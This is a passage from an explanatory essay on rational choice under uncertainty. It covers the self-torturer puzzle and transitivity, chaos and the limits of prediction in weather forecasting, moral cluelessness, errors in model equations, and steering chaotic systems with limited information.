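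### The self-torturer

Luce's drinker has a threshold because of a dull palate. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) presents a case in which it seems reasonable to keep a threshold even if one could drop it. A person wears a device that delivers a constant electric current, controlled by a dial with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week they may turn the dial up by one setting in return for $10,000, but they can never turn it down. They have tried all the settings and cannot feel any difference between one and the next. Yet setting 1,000 is so painful that they would give back all the money to return to 0.

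At every setting, turning the dial once more seems to bring $10,000 and no additional pain. Quinn thought the resulting preferences were intransitive but natural, and that the theory of rational choice had to change to accommodate them.

*Self torture and group beneficence* (Arntzenius and McCarthy, 1997) replies that neighbouring settings cannot all feel the same. Suppose that during the trial period the person describes how each setting feels many times and keeps a record. If every setting had the same record as the next, settings 0 and 1,000 would have the same record too. So some neighbouring settings must have different records, perhaps because the person calls one "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4%. That is evidence of a difference in pain, and someone who cares about pain should take it into account.

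Voorhoeve and Binmore develop this into a choice between probability distributions. Setting 10 might offer $100,000 and an 82% chance of feeling no discomfort at any given moment, while setting 11 offers $110,000 and an 81% chance. The person has to decide whether $10,000 is worth one percentage point, and at some setting may decide it isn't. They suggest that anyone still tempted to ignore each small increase compare every setting with a distant one, such as 0, and put a price on the difference. Someone might value a move from 0 to setting 11 at $60,000, and pay up to $50,000 to avoid a move from 0 to setting 749. This gives every setting a single number, so the ranking has to be transitive.

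Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt that the records capture what matters. The person may care only about how they feel now, and they may feel no difference between two settings now even if they describe them differently on other occasions.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, argues without relying on descriptions of experience. He discusses a thousand people who can each raise the power of a "discomfort machine" by one level, but his reasoning also applies to the dial. Suppose there are two tickets for the same fair lottery, which has a thousand possible results. The first ticket gives the holder a setting from 0 to 999, depending on the result. The second gives a setting one higher for each result, from 1 to 1,000. If no setting is worse than the one below it, the second ticket is no worse whatever the result, and it should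 be permissible to give someone the second instead of the first. But the tickets' chances differ only in that the first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of no pain, while the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of agony. The second ticket is plainly worse, so at least one setting must be worse than the one below it.

Elga's argument does not identify the setting. It depends on the principle that an act is permissible if it leaves the only person affected no worse off in any state. This principle is hard to reject, and the argument does not require a theory of vagueness. The argument also counts against Luce's threshold, because a drinker who regards each cup as no worse than the one before would have to accept a lottery over the last 400 cups in place of the same lottery over the first 400.

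Tenenbaum and Raffman's second objection concerns smokers who would always prefer to smoke the next cigarette but would rather not smoke at all than smoke for a lifetime. If each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, every choice is the same as the last, so the risk never begins to outweigh the pleasure.

An agent that maximises expected utility cannot prefer smoking each cigarette to skipping it, yet prefer never smoking to a lifetime of smoking, if its utility is the total pleasure minus the cost of cancer. Say each cigarette gives a pleasure of 1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing cancer. A lifetime of 200,000 cigarettes carries a risk of about 86%, so it is worse than not smoking only if cancer costs more than about 231,000. At that cost, the first cigarette has an expected cost of more than 2.3, over twice its pleasure, so the agent should never start.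 Tenenbaum and Raffman could reply that the smoker's preferences are ordinary and that a theory should not forbid them. The calculation shows only that someone with these preferences is undercounting either the risk of each cigarette or the pleasure of a lifetime's smoking.

Their own solution is that avoiding a life of pain is a vague project, one that does not fail at any definite point. Such a project gives the person permission to stop turning the dial at some stage, even if one more turn would have a higher utility considered by itself. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, answers that no special permission is necessary. In his worked example, money adds 5 to utility with each turn of the dial, while the disutility of pain grows by about a third each time:

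| Turn of the dial | Utility gained from money | Utility lost through pain |
|---|---|---|
| From 9 to 10 | 5 | 4.3 |
| From 10 to 11 | 5 | 5.8 |

This person should stop at 10. A real person's preferences are less definite, so the best stopping point may be vague. Elson compares the belief that every turn is worth taking with the belief that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into a non-heap. Both beliefs are tempting but must be false somewhere, even if nobody can say where. He recommends stopping anywhere in the borderline region. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) denies that the project is vague at all, on the grounds that an interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree.

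Elson's answer works best if each increase is small but noticeable. He admits that imperceptible increases are a problem for every view, because pain is bad only if it feels bad. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter in *Paradox Lost*, accepts that pain can increase in ways the person cannot detect by introspection, and holds that such an increase can outweigh a benefit they can detect. Elga's lottery supports this position because it shows that some increase must make things worse even if the person cannot distinguish any two neighbouring settings.

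Some philosophers deny that rational preferences must always be transitive. Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010) disputes the money-pump argument and argues that choosing on the basis of intransitive preferences is not irrational. Even if they are right, the threshold agent is incoherent in the sense used here, because its preferences violate transitivity, which is an axiom of expected utility. An agent that averages over the possibilities its instruments leave open satisfies this axiom however coarse the instruments are, provided it has a single probability distribution to average with, since sets of distributions raise other problems.

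An agent that finds averaging too much work can still limit the damage from a threshold by comparing each new option with its first option instead of its current one. If the coffee drinker does this, they will stop swapping cups once the sugar has risen by half a cube.

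## Chaotic systems and the limits of prediction

In a chaotic system, two states that start out almost identical become very different, although both follow the same exact laws. This is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this behaviour in a simple set of equations for convection. In such a system, the twentieth binary digit of a measurement can determine what happens twenty steps later, so even an agent with a clear goal may be unable to tell which act would serve it.

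### How fast errors grow

If δ₀ is a small error in the agent's estimate of the present state, the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ · exp(λt).

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small errors grow. In a chaotic system it is positive. If the agent can tolerate an error of up to Δ, its forecasts remain useful until about

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because the prediction horizon T depends on the logarithm of the initial error δ₀, each halving of that error extends T by the same amount, ln 2/λ. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) stress in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the formula holds only while both δ₀ and Δ are small.

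The simplest example is the doubling map. Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part if there is one. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole number deletes the digit that has crossed the point. Suppose an instrument reports the first three digits of x as 0.101:

| Step | What the agent knows about the number | Forecast of the leading digit |
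|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101… | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01… | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1… | 1 |
| 3 | Nothing | Even odds |

An agent that knows k digits can therefore make k correct forecasts of the leading digit, counting the present one. After that, if every value of x was equally likely before the measurement, it can only guess. Each extra digit adds one more correct forecast. An instrument that reports 13 digits instead of three is 1,024 times as precise and lets the agent forecast ten steps further.

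Heninger (2023), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, makes a similar calculation for pinball. A ball bounces without friction among three round disks of radius R, separated by gaps of at least L. If the ball's path shifts sideways by a tiny distance d, the ball strikes the disk at a point where the surface's angle differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the old and new paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After the ball crosses the gap, the paths are at least 2L/R times as far apart as before the bounce. With disks 2 cm in radius and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

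An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the agent cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Knowing the ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre would let the agent forecast about six bounces, so making the measurement ten thousand times more precise roughly doubles the number of bounces it can forecast. Heninger argues that the limit would apply even to a superintelligence, although an agent that can keep measuring the ball as it moves is in a better position (see the next section).

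### Flows with a finite horizon

In pinball and the doubling map, an agent could in principle predict as far ahead as it likes by measuring precisely enough. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is impossible for some fluids. Two states of such a fluid that differ by a small error will, within a finite time, become as different as two states picked at random, and this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

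Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that perfect observations allow the model to forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes removes the errors at the smallest scale, but errors at the next scale down take over, and they grow faster because small eddies change more quickly than large ones. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on. Even infinitely many halvings give a total of

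7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

Valadão and colleagues describe the same effect by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error. In turbulence, an error of size δ grows at a rate proportional to 1/δ². The time it takes to grow from δ₀ to Δ is then proportional to Δ² − δ₀², instead of the logarithm in the earlier formula. As δ₀ shrinks to zero, this time approaches a limit proportional to Δ². An agent whose initial error is a tenth of what it can tolerate already has 99% of the longest possible horizon, so better instruments can add at most the remaining 1%.

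This growth law fails below the size of the smallest eddies, where the fluid's viscosity smooths the motion. Errors smaller than that grow exponentially, so the logarithmic formula applies again. But the atmosphere is so turbulent that this makes no practical difference. Extending the horizon by the time the largest eddies take to turn over would require reducing the error by a factor with more than 13,000 digits, based on the figures Valadão and colleagues give for ordinary wind. The random motion of molecules would ruin the forecast long before the error became that small.

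Palmer notes that nobody knows whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a finite prediction horizon however small the initial error. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) finds evidence of the effect in atmospheric simulations and weather forecasts, for errors that are small by the standards of weather but large compared with the smallest eddies. It also finds that the effect comes and goes, so the horizon is shorter on some days than on others.

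### How far ahead the weather can be forecast

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in which errors in a model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. If errors of every size doubled at that rate, measuring the initial state ten times as precisely would add almost 17 days. But Vonich and Hakim also cite a 2019 estimate that a tenfold improvement on current precision would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days in total.

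Forecasters often call a forecast skilful as long as its predicted departures from normal conditions correlate with the real ones at 0.6 or higher. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, by this standard, the machine-learning model Pangu-Weather predicts large-scale pressure patterns for 9.3 days. At ECMWF, the European weather centre, machine-learning models typically reduce errors in medium-range forecasts by 5–15% compared with older, physics-based models, according to Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. For precipitation, this means that forecasts are equally accurate between half a day and a day further ahead. Forecasts for the third and fourth weeks have barely improved.

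Vonich and Hakim found that GraphCast, another machine-learning model, can follow the real weather for a month, past the two-week limit, from some initial states. They took its forecasts for 2020 and adjusted the initial states until the forecasts matched what had actually happened. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and in the longest runs they remained skilful for 27.5 days. No forecaster could have used this method at the time, because it requires knowing the future weather. The adjusted states reduced the error of Pangu-Weather by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast. The experiment therefore doesn't show that better measurements would reveal the initial states that GraphCast needs for a month-long forecast.

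Machine-learning weather models may also be a poor guide to the value of better instruments. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that very small initial errors grew at a constant exponential rate in these models, but much faster at first in physics-based models. They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn how those motions affect large-scale weather on average, but not how quickly they amplify errors. A version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time, and so leaves out less, shows faster error growth but loses its skill after two days. An agent that used the standard version to decide whether to buy a more precise instrument might overestimate the benefit.

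### When distant states stop separating acts

Beyond the prediction horizon, an agent still has a probability distribution over states, and its utility function still assigns each state a value. But those states may no longer give the agent any reason to prefer one act to another.

The relevant property is called mixing. Roughly, a system is mixing if every probability distribution that is spread over some range of states, however narrow, tends towards the same long-run distribution. If two acts a and b merely give the system different starting points, then for any bounded utility function U over its states,

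E[U(sₜ) | a] − E[U(sₜ) | b] → 0 as t grows,

where sₜ is the state at time t.

The doubling map is mixing. Suppose an agent's utility is the value of x at some later step, and it can choose between two acts. Act a makes large values more likely, with a probability density of 2x, and act b makes small values more likely, with a density of 2(1 − x). The initial expected values of x are 2/3 and 1/3, and each step halves their distance from 1/2. After one step they are 0.583 and 0.417, and after ten steps they differ by only 0.0003. If the effort of act a reduces the agent's utility by 0.001, the agent should choose act a when its utility depends on x at step five, where the expected values differ by 0.010, but not when it depends on x at step ten.

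The actual results of the two acts do not converge in this way. If the value of x at step ten under one act is unrelated to its value under the other, the two values differ by 1/3 on average. So the agent's choice may matter as much at step ten as at the start, but the agent has almost no idea which act will turn out better.

Better measurement only delays the convergence. If the agent knows k digits of x and nothing about the rest, it can predict the effects of its acts for nearly k steps. After k steps, its distribution is spread evenly over the whole range. For a real system, the atmosphere, Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory that guarantees the eventual loss of predictability does not determine how quickly it happens.

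An agent in a mixing system does not have to stop caring about the distant future. It can leave a sufficiently distant state out of its calculations because including it would add nearly the same number to the expected utility of every act. Even if it values all future steps equally, the total may depend mostly on the first few. In the example, if the agent's utility is the sum of x over all steps, the difference between the acts is

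1/3 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 2/3,

and half of it comes from the very first term. With a discount factor of 0.9 the difference is 0.61. Near-term rewards can thus settle a choice even though the agent has no useful forecast of most of what will follow.

### What the agent can still influence

Many chaotic systems are not mixing in every respect, partly because some quantities are conserved. In Heninger's idealised pinball, the ball never changes speed. After 12 bounces the agent has no idea where the ball is, but still knows its speed. An agent that wants a fast ball therefore has the same reason to launch it hard whether the agent cares about the ball's speed at the third bounce or the thousandth.

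An act may also change the long-run distribution. Nobody can predict the next number on a fair roulette wheel, but someone who tilts the wheel can expect certain numbers to come up more often while it stays tilted. A change in atmospheric carbon dioxide can also alter the average temperature decades later, though no one can forecast the weather on a particular day that far ahead. Heninger and Johnson observe in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when their detailed motion is not. They add that this fails if the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time.

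Averages and slow-moving quantities can also be predicted further ahead. *Living with the butterfly effect* measures a "forecast skill horizon", the time after which a set of forecasts is no better than the historical record. For averages over large areas and long periods, this can be well over two weeks. ECMWF reported that its 2013 system could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large pattern of tropical rainfall, about 27 days ahead, and monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead. An agent may therefore have useful forecasts if its utility depends on rainfall over a season, even when it would have none if its utility depended on rain at a wedding.

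A system may have several regimes, each with its own typical behaviour. If the system never leaves the regime it starts in, an act that selects the regime has a permanent effect. Iowa State University's *Climate Predictability* reports that Lorenz used the term "almost intransitive" for systems that stay in one regime for a long time and then switch more or less abruptly to another. In such systems, the effect of selecting a regime fades slowly. Suppose an agent can choose the initial regime of a system that has one good regime and one bad one, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching at each step. The probability of being in the good regime 100 steps later is about 0.91 if the agent chose the good one and 0.09 if it chose the bad one. The difference between these probabilities takes about 350 steps to fall to one half.

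### Cluelessness

An act can matter far more than the agent can foresee, and this has led to a dispute in moral philosophy. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman (2000) imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman's argument also applies to less extreme cases, because any act that determines whether someone lives, or when people meet and have children, changes who exists in every later generation. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so if the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, we have almost no idea which acts are right.

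Weather scientists disagree about whether tiny disturbances can have large effects. A letter to Physics Today about Palmer's article argues that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules would absorb the disturbance from its wings. Valadão and colleagues tested a similar case in a simplified model of turbulence. A disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies shrank at first and later grew exponentially, but it could shrink so far that thermal noise swamped it. Lenman's argument doesn't depend on whether a butterfly can cause a tornado, because delaying someone for a minute is a much larger disturbance and can change which child they conceive without affecting the weather.

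The usual reply is that unforeseeable consequences cancel out in expectation. The woman's descendants might include a tyrant, but they might equally include someone who would stop a tyrant. If the agent has no more reason to expect one than the other, the two possibilities don't affect the difference in expected utility, and the agent can decide by what it can foresee. This requires the agent to treat the good and bad possibilities as equally likely, and Lenman objects that the principles for doing so are controversial. He also thinks that foreseeable consequences would then provide only a very weak reason for the choice. It would be like rejecting one of two plans for the D-Day landings because it would injure a dog, with no idea which plan would lead to more deaths.

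Lenman is right that the foreseeable difference may be tiny compared with what is at stake. But for an agent that maximises expected utility, the size of the stakes does not matter if they are the same for both plans. If the plans are equal in every other respect the agent can assess, it should choose the one that spares the dog.

The reply has a better basis when the system is mixing, because the agent doesn't need to assume that its acts have equally good prospects in the distant future. The dynamics make those prospects converge even if they start out unequal. However, nobody has shown that human history is mixing, and it is hard to see how it could be while populations, technologies and institutions keep changing. The case that historical consequences cancel out therefore still rests mostly on the symmetry of the agent's evidence.

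In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) accepts that symmetry is enough in simple cases. Helping someone across a road may affect the timing of many later events, but we have no reason to think the effects would be better or worse than those of not helping. But she argues that in what she calls complex cluelessness, the agent has some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

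Alice's donation to fight malaria, the earlier example of a hidden reward, may be such a case. Saving children's lives could increase the population, or parents could respond by having fewer children. A larger population could help or harm later generations. These effects are systematic and there are arguments for each, so Alice cannot assume that they cancel out. In terms of the doubling map, her choice resembles changing the rule more than choosing a starting point.

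Suppose the donation has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and a long-run effect of either +50 or −50. If p is the probability that the effect is good, the donation's expected utility is 1 + 50(2p − 1). At p = 0.5 this is 1, so Alice should donate. At p = 0.48 it is −1, so she shouldn't. With a single probability distribution, Alice can still choose, but her choice depends on a difference of a few hundredths that she may have no way to justify. Greaves considers representing Alice's uncertainty by a range of probabilities. If p could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected utility runs from −4 to 6, and Alice's probabilities do not determine whether donating is better.

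Greaves's cases therefore show that distant effects cancel out of a decision only when the agent's possible acts have similar long-run tendencies. Otherwise, the distant effects remain in the calculation and may dominate it, however poorly the agent can estimate them.

### Slightly wrong equations

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows the laws governing the system. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) asks what happens if the laws in the agent's model are slightly wrong. The demon, from an essay by Pierre-Simon Laplace, knows the exact state of the world and its exact laws, and can calculate without limit. Its first apprentice knows the laws but not the exact state, so it can give correct probabilities instead of point forecasts. Its second apprentice knows neither exactly. Frigg and colleagues argue that this apprentice cannot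 do the same, because a small error in the laws can make its probabilities badly misleading.

Their example is the number of fish in a pond, expressed as a fraction x of the maximum. The apprentice's model is the logistic map, in which next year's population is

y = 4x(1 − x).

The equation for the true population has a small extra term. With the parameter values used, it gives y − 0.02y(1 − y), where y is the model's forecast for the next year, so a one-year forecast is never wrong by more than 0.005. This differs from a missing state, which a later section covers, because the model includes every possible population and has only a small error in how one year's population determines the next.

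Suppose the population starts at exactly 0.3 and the apprentice knows this:

| Year | Model | True population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The apprentice knows the initial state perfectly, so the forecast fails only because the equation is wrong. Allowing for some uncertainty about that state does not solve the problem. If the apprentice knows only that the population is within 0.0001 of 0.3, its model predicts a value between about 0.42 and 0.48 in year eight. The true population will be between about 0.32 and 0.37, a range to which the apprentice gives no probability, so it would confidently bet that the population will exceed 0.4 and would be certain to lose. Frigg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary casino that uses the model to set odds on the fish population and loses its money to its customers.

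Like the agent that overestimated its hearing in the tiger problem, this agent has the right utilities but averages them using the wrong probabilities. It could average over several equations, just as the other agent could average over possible accuracies, but both would need a prior.

An agent may also have trouble finding out that its model of the system, rather than its estimate of the initial state, needs correcting. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) corrected inaccurate forecasts either by adjusting GraphCast's initial state and keeping the model fixed, or by adjusting the model and keeping the initial state fixed. Both methods improved the forecasts by similar amounts, so the improvement alone was not enough to locate the error. They made some progress by adjusting both at once and accepting a change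 to the initial state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' average reductions in error then fell from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the new initial states contained fewer corrections for GraphCast's own faults. This check would not detect a fault that both models share.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied to Frigg and colleagues in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016). They treat the fish example as an argument by analogy, and object that much of climate science differs from the pond in ways that weaken the analogy. The pond forecaster wants the population in a particular year, while climate scientists often want to know how an average over decades will respond to a change such as more carbon dioxide. A model that is useless for forecasting a particular year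 can still be adequate for estimating that response.

The fish example illustrates this reply. The long-run average population in the model is 0.5, and the true average is, to a first approximation, 0.4975. The error in the average is therefore only half the largest error the model can make in one year. An agent can rely on the model if its utility depends on the average catch over a century, but not if it has bet on the catch in year eight.

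A small error in a model can substantially change its long-run statistics. Suppose a model uses the logistic map with a multiplier of 4 when the true multiplier is 3.83, an error of about 4%. The true population settles into a three-year cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, with an average of 0.54. The model's average is fairly close, but it predicts that the population will fall below 0.1 in about one year in five, which never happens in the true cycle.

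## Steering a system that cannot be predicted

An agent can steer a chaotic system without knowing where the system would go by itself, as long as it keeps measuring the system and corrects each error before it grows too large. If the agent measures and acts only once, it soon loses track of the results.

### One digit at a time

Suppose an agent wants to keep a number x close to zero. At each step x doubles, and the agent can then add or subtract any amount. At the start the agent knows only that x is between −1 and 1. If x is 0.3 and the agent does nothing, x will be above 300 after ten steps.

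The agent's instrument gives it one bit per step, which shows whether x is positive or negative. If x is positive, it is between 0 and 1 and will double to between 0 and 2, so the agent subtracts 1. If x is negative, the agent adds 1. In both cases, x ends each step between −1 and 1. For example, from 0.3 it goes to −0.4, 0.2, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6.

Each doubling makes the agent's uncertainty twice as large, and each new digit halves it. To forecast x twenty steps ahead without acting, the agent would need about twenty digits at the start. When it steers, it also receives twenty digits, but one at a time, after the doubling has made each one large enough for a crude instrument to read.

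One digit per step is only just enough, and it fails if there is any noise. Suppose a random disturbance moves x by up to 0.1 either way at each step. The range of possible values then grows by 0.2 every step, without limit. An instrument that distinguishes three equal parts of the range solves the problem. If the range has width L, the agent narrows it to L/3, the doubling makes it 2L/3, and the noise adds 0.2. The width therefore settles at 0.6, which keeps x within 0.3 of zero. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that three possible readings is the minimum here. In general, if errors grow by a factor a per step, the agent needs an instrument with one more possible reading than the whole-number part of a.

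### The data-rate theorem

The agent can also manage with one digit per step if it occasionally gets a second. In the noisy example, a second digit at every tenth step keeps the range from ever becoming wider than 4, so x stays within 2 of zero. The average rate is then 1.1 digits per step. Any average above 1 would work, but x can stray further when the rate is closer to 1.

The data-rate theorem generalises this to linear systems with several variables. Such a system has eigenvalues, which are the factors by which errors grow or shrink in its different directions. An agent can keep the system bounded if it receives information at a rate R, in binary digits per step, such that

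R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|,

where the sum runs over the unstable eigenvalues, those with a magnitude above 1. If errors double in one direction, grow by half in another and shrink in a third, the agent needs more than log₂ 2 + log₂ 1.5 = 1.58 digits per step. The third direction needs none, because its errors disappear by themselves.

No strategy can keep the state within bounds at a lower rate. After n steps, the agent has received one of at most 2ⁿᴿ possible records, so it has at most that many sequences of corrections. A correction moves all the states that fit a record by the same amount, so it does not bring them closer together. But at every step, the volume of possible states in the unstable directions is multiplied by the product of the unstable eigenvalues. If this product exceeds 2ᴿ, there are eventually too few records to keep every possible state within bounds.

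*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits several authors with the result for systems without noise, and Tatikonda and Mitter with one of the more general versions. *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates* (Nair and Evans, 2005) extended the result to systems with random disturbances.

These results assume that every digit arrives correctly. If messages can fail, the agent may have to accept occasional large errors. Suppose each reading has a one-in-ten chance of getting lost. The chance of losing ten in a row is 10⁻¹⁰, and an error grows about a thousandfold in that time. Larger errors are rarer, but their probability falls only as a power of their size. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that, over a broad class of unreliable channels, no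 controller can make this probability fall faster than a power law. An agent with such a channel can make large errors rare but can't rule them out, so its designers should not give it a goal that a single large error would ruin.

### Holding a chaotic system with small nudges

A chaotic system stays within bounds on its own but wanders unpredictably inside them. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in 1990 how to make it behave regularly with very little force. Their method relies on the unstable periodic orbits in a chaotic system. A system exactly on one of these orbits would repeat the same cycle forever. In practice, it passes close to one, drifts away, and later comes close again. The agent waits for a close approach and then uses small nudges to keep the system near the orbit.

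In the fish pond model from the previous section, a population of x becomes 4x(1 − x) the next year. A population of exactly 0.75 stays the same, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. But a population of 0.75 + e becomes about 0.75 − 2e a year later, so small errors roughly double and change sign.

Suppose the agent can raise or lower the multiplier of 4 by up to 0.1, perhaps by feeding the fish a little more or less. A change of d moves the next population by about 0.75 × 0.25 × d = 0.1875d. To cancel the drift of −2e, the agent sets d to 2e/0.1875, or about 10.7e. If the population is 0.755, the agent raises the multiplier by 0.053, and the next population is 0.7498 instead of 0.7399.

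With nudges of at most 0.1, the agent can cancel the drift in one year only if the population is within 0.0094 of 0.75. An uncontrolled population is that close in only about 1.4% of years, so the agent may have to wait a century before it can do this. After that, the nudges stay small. With an instrument accurate to 0.001, the agent can keep the population within about 0.002 of 0.75 indefinitely, whereas a forecast based on the same instrument would be useless within about ten years.

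Ott and Spano (1995), in *Controlling Chaos*, present this as a paradox, because the sensitivity that prevents long-range prediction also allows tiny perturbations to control the system. According to doc.surf's *Control of chaos*, experimenters have used this method, or a related one by Pyragas that adjusts the system continuously, on turbulent fluids, oscillating chemical reactions and heart tissue.

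### What the agent needs

The agent needs only a rough model of how the system behaves near its target. If the agent in the example believes that errors grow by a factor g each year when they actually double, its nudge leaves an error of (g − 2)e, which is smaller in size than e for any g between 1 and 3.

A model can therefore be good enough for steering even if it is useless for forecasting. If Laplace's second apprentice used its slightly wrong equation for the pond to choose nudges rather than to forecast, it could hold the true population at about 0.746 indefinitely. The error in the equation is the same every year, but the apprentice measures the resulting population and corrects any deviation before it can grow.

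The agent doesn't always need equations either. UTCS Artificial Intelligence's *Controlling Chaos* describes neural networks that learned to stabilise the logistic map and a similar two-variable system despite noise, without being given the fixed points in advance. Uncertainty about how fast errors grow does make control less precise. If the growth factor in the earlier example with three readings per step can vary between 1.8 and 2.2 instead of being exactly 2, the same equal divisions keep the range of possible values to a width of 1 instead of 0.6 in the long run. The agent may still succeed when the factor has no upper limit. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy for controlling such a system using a limited number of digits per step.

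Measurements also have to arrive in time. If the agent at the pond gets a reading only every fifth year, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.032 before the next one. The error would double to 0.064 the following year, and the largest nudge can remove only 0.019 of that, so the agent has lost control and must wait for another close approach. More frequent readings or stronger nudges would have prevented this.

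AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) adds that the agent must be able to act on the same sort of thing that the disturbances affect, and do so faster than chaos amplifies them. The page argues that this is why nobody could completely control a human brain. Where the brain is chaotic, errors can grow substantially in less than a second, and some may start with the motion of individual molecules, so a controller would need to make precise microscopic corrections inside the brain more than once a second.

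### Goals that an agent can pursue by steering

Suppose the agent at the pond gets a utility of 1 for every year in which the population is between 0.7 and 0.8. It will succeed in about 7% of years if it does nothing, but if it steers, it will succeed every year once it has gained control. It can pursue this goal for a thousand years without forecasting more than a year ahead.

The earlier result about mixing systems doesn't rule this out, because it concerned acts that only change the system's starting point. An agent that steers keeps changing how the system develops, so its choice of policy can still make a large difference to expected utility in the distant future.

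Now suppose the agent's utility is 1 if the population in year 1,000 is within a millionth of 0.75, and 0 otherwise. With an instrument accurate to 0.001, the agent can keep the population near 0.75 until the end, but it will hit the target only by luck. If it could not change the population, its chance of success, even with a much wider target, would be little more than the long-run frequency with which the population falls in that range. An agent can achieve a goal about a distant state if it can still measure and act shortly before the date, and if its last few measurements are precise enough for the target.

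Designers who want an agent to keep a quantity within bounds therefore have to choose bounds that the agent's instruments and the noise allow. In the doubling example with noise, the agent cannot guarantee a range narrower than 0.2, however accurate its instrument, because a new disturbance arrives after every reading. A utility function that rewards only a narrower range is well defined, but the agent cannot be sure of keeping the quantity within that range.

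A goal of this kind also gives the agent a lasting reason to keep its sensors working. Hibbard's agent could do without them in a deterministic environment once it had an accurate model. But in a chaotic environment, even a deterministic one, its knowledge of the state would soon become outdated without sensors.

### Does chaos limit skill?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can achieve, even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power. Skill depends on planning, which depends on prediction, and in a chaotic system more intelligence soon stops improving predictions. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) applies this argument to his pinball game, where the ball's path cannot be predicted beyond 12 bounces. He concludes that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently.

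Heninger also describes how professionals get high scores. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the board. He thinks this supports his view, because the players succeed where the ball is predictable. His critics draw the opposite conclusion. One of them, replying to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, objects that predicting a ball is different from controlling one, and that the essay never shows a limit on scores. The critic gives the example of an agent with two actions, one that leads to a completely chaotic environment and one that earns the maximum reward. The agent should always choose the second and doesn't need to understand the first.

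The same reply points out that fast control can compensate for poor prediction and weak influence. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would disperse in milliseconds, but simple, very fast controllers can contain it. Some systems can be controlled without measurement, such as a pendulum, which stays balanced upside down if its pivot vibrates quickly enough.

The data-rate theorem gives a rough estimate of how much information a player would need to steer the ball in Heninger's game. Suppose the player could measure the ball and adjust its path between bounces, perhaps with a magnet under the table. If errors grow fivefold with each bounce, the player would need a little more than log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per bounce. The limit of 12 bounces applies to a player who launches the ball and then only watches.

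Critics can fairly say that a finite prediction horizon does not make control impossible, but a system whose errors grow faster is harder to predict and requires more information to steer. In the doubling example, the agent loses one digit of its forecast at every step and needs one digit per step for control. Some critics therefore go too far. For example, a comment on *Security Mindset*, a later post about hacking pinball scores, claims that the difficulty of controlling something is unrelated to the difficulty of predicting it.

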